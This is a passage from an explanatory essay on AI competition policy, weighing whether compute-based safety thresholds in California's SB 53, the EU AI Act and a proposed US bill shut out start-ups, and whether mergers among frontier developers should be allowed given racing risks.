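Existing safety laws provide some evidence on whether such rules keep out newcomers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its most demanding duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only if the developer's annual revenue also exceeds $500 million. That much training costs about $140 million, assuming an Nvidia H100 chip costs $2 an hour and performs 400 trillion useful operations a second. Most start-ups are far below both thresholds.

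The burden would still be heavier for smaller developers. If complying cost $10 million a year, a developer with annual revenue of $500 million would spend 2% of its revenue on it, while Anthropic would spend about 0.015% at its current revenue rate. But spending an extra 2% is unlikely to stop a company that can already afford to train frontier models.

The charge is more plausible against the EU's AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, which would cost about $14 million at the same price. A well-funded start-up could reach that level early on. It would then have to test its model for serious risks, reduce them and report incidents, unless it persuaded the Commission that the model wasn't dangerous.

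The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would cover only developers above a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill's sponsors also want audits to depend on a company's revenue and resources.

Thresholds that exempt newcomers can also exempt a dangerous one. If the computation needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, as Goldstein and Salib's estimate implies, then in two years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using an eighth as many, and would fall below California's threshold. If a government wants common rules to stop developers from racing, those rules will eventually have to cover anyone who could catch up.

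### The case for leaving large developers alone

Some economists think the authorities should worry less about company size. In *In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress* (2026), Mark Jamison of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that anyone who wants to block a merger should have to prove that it would do harm. Under the current merger guidelines, when two large competitors want to merge, they have to show that the merger would not do harm. His evidence is that mergers in industries such as hard drives and cloud computing often coincided with more research or better products, and that technologies bought by large companies often spread more widely afterwards. He accepts that results vary and that patents and research spending are crude measures of innovation.

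Goldstein and Salib reach a similar conclusion by comparing market power to a patent, which lets an inventor charge more for a while as a reward for the invention. They think price controls would be especially harmful because developers would have less reason to invest in better models. They suggest that if market power did build up, the best remedy might be to do nothing, at least for now.

Jamison's evidence comes from industries in which a mistake couldn't kill everyone. He also treats faster progress as a benefit, though people who fear the race would see much of it as a danger. If he is right that larger companies innovate faster, a merger between two leading developers could bring AGI closer, contrary to most of the models of racing.

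Waiting to act on a merger is sensible if the worst outcome is high prices, because a government can regulate those later. It is riskier if the merger might give one company a long lead. Competition agencies can stop a merger before the teams combine, but they would struggle to recreate an independent competitor years afterwards, especially if the government had come to depend on the merged company's AI.
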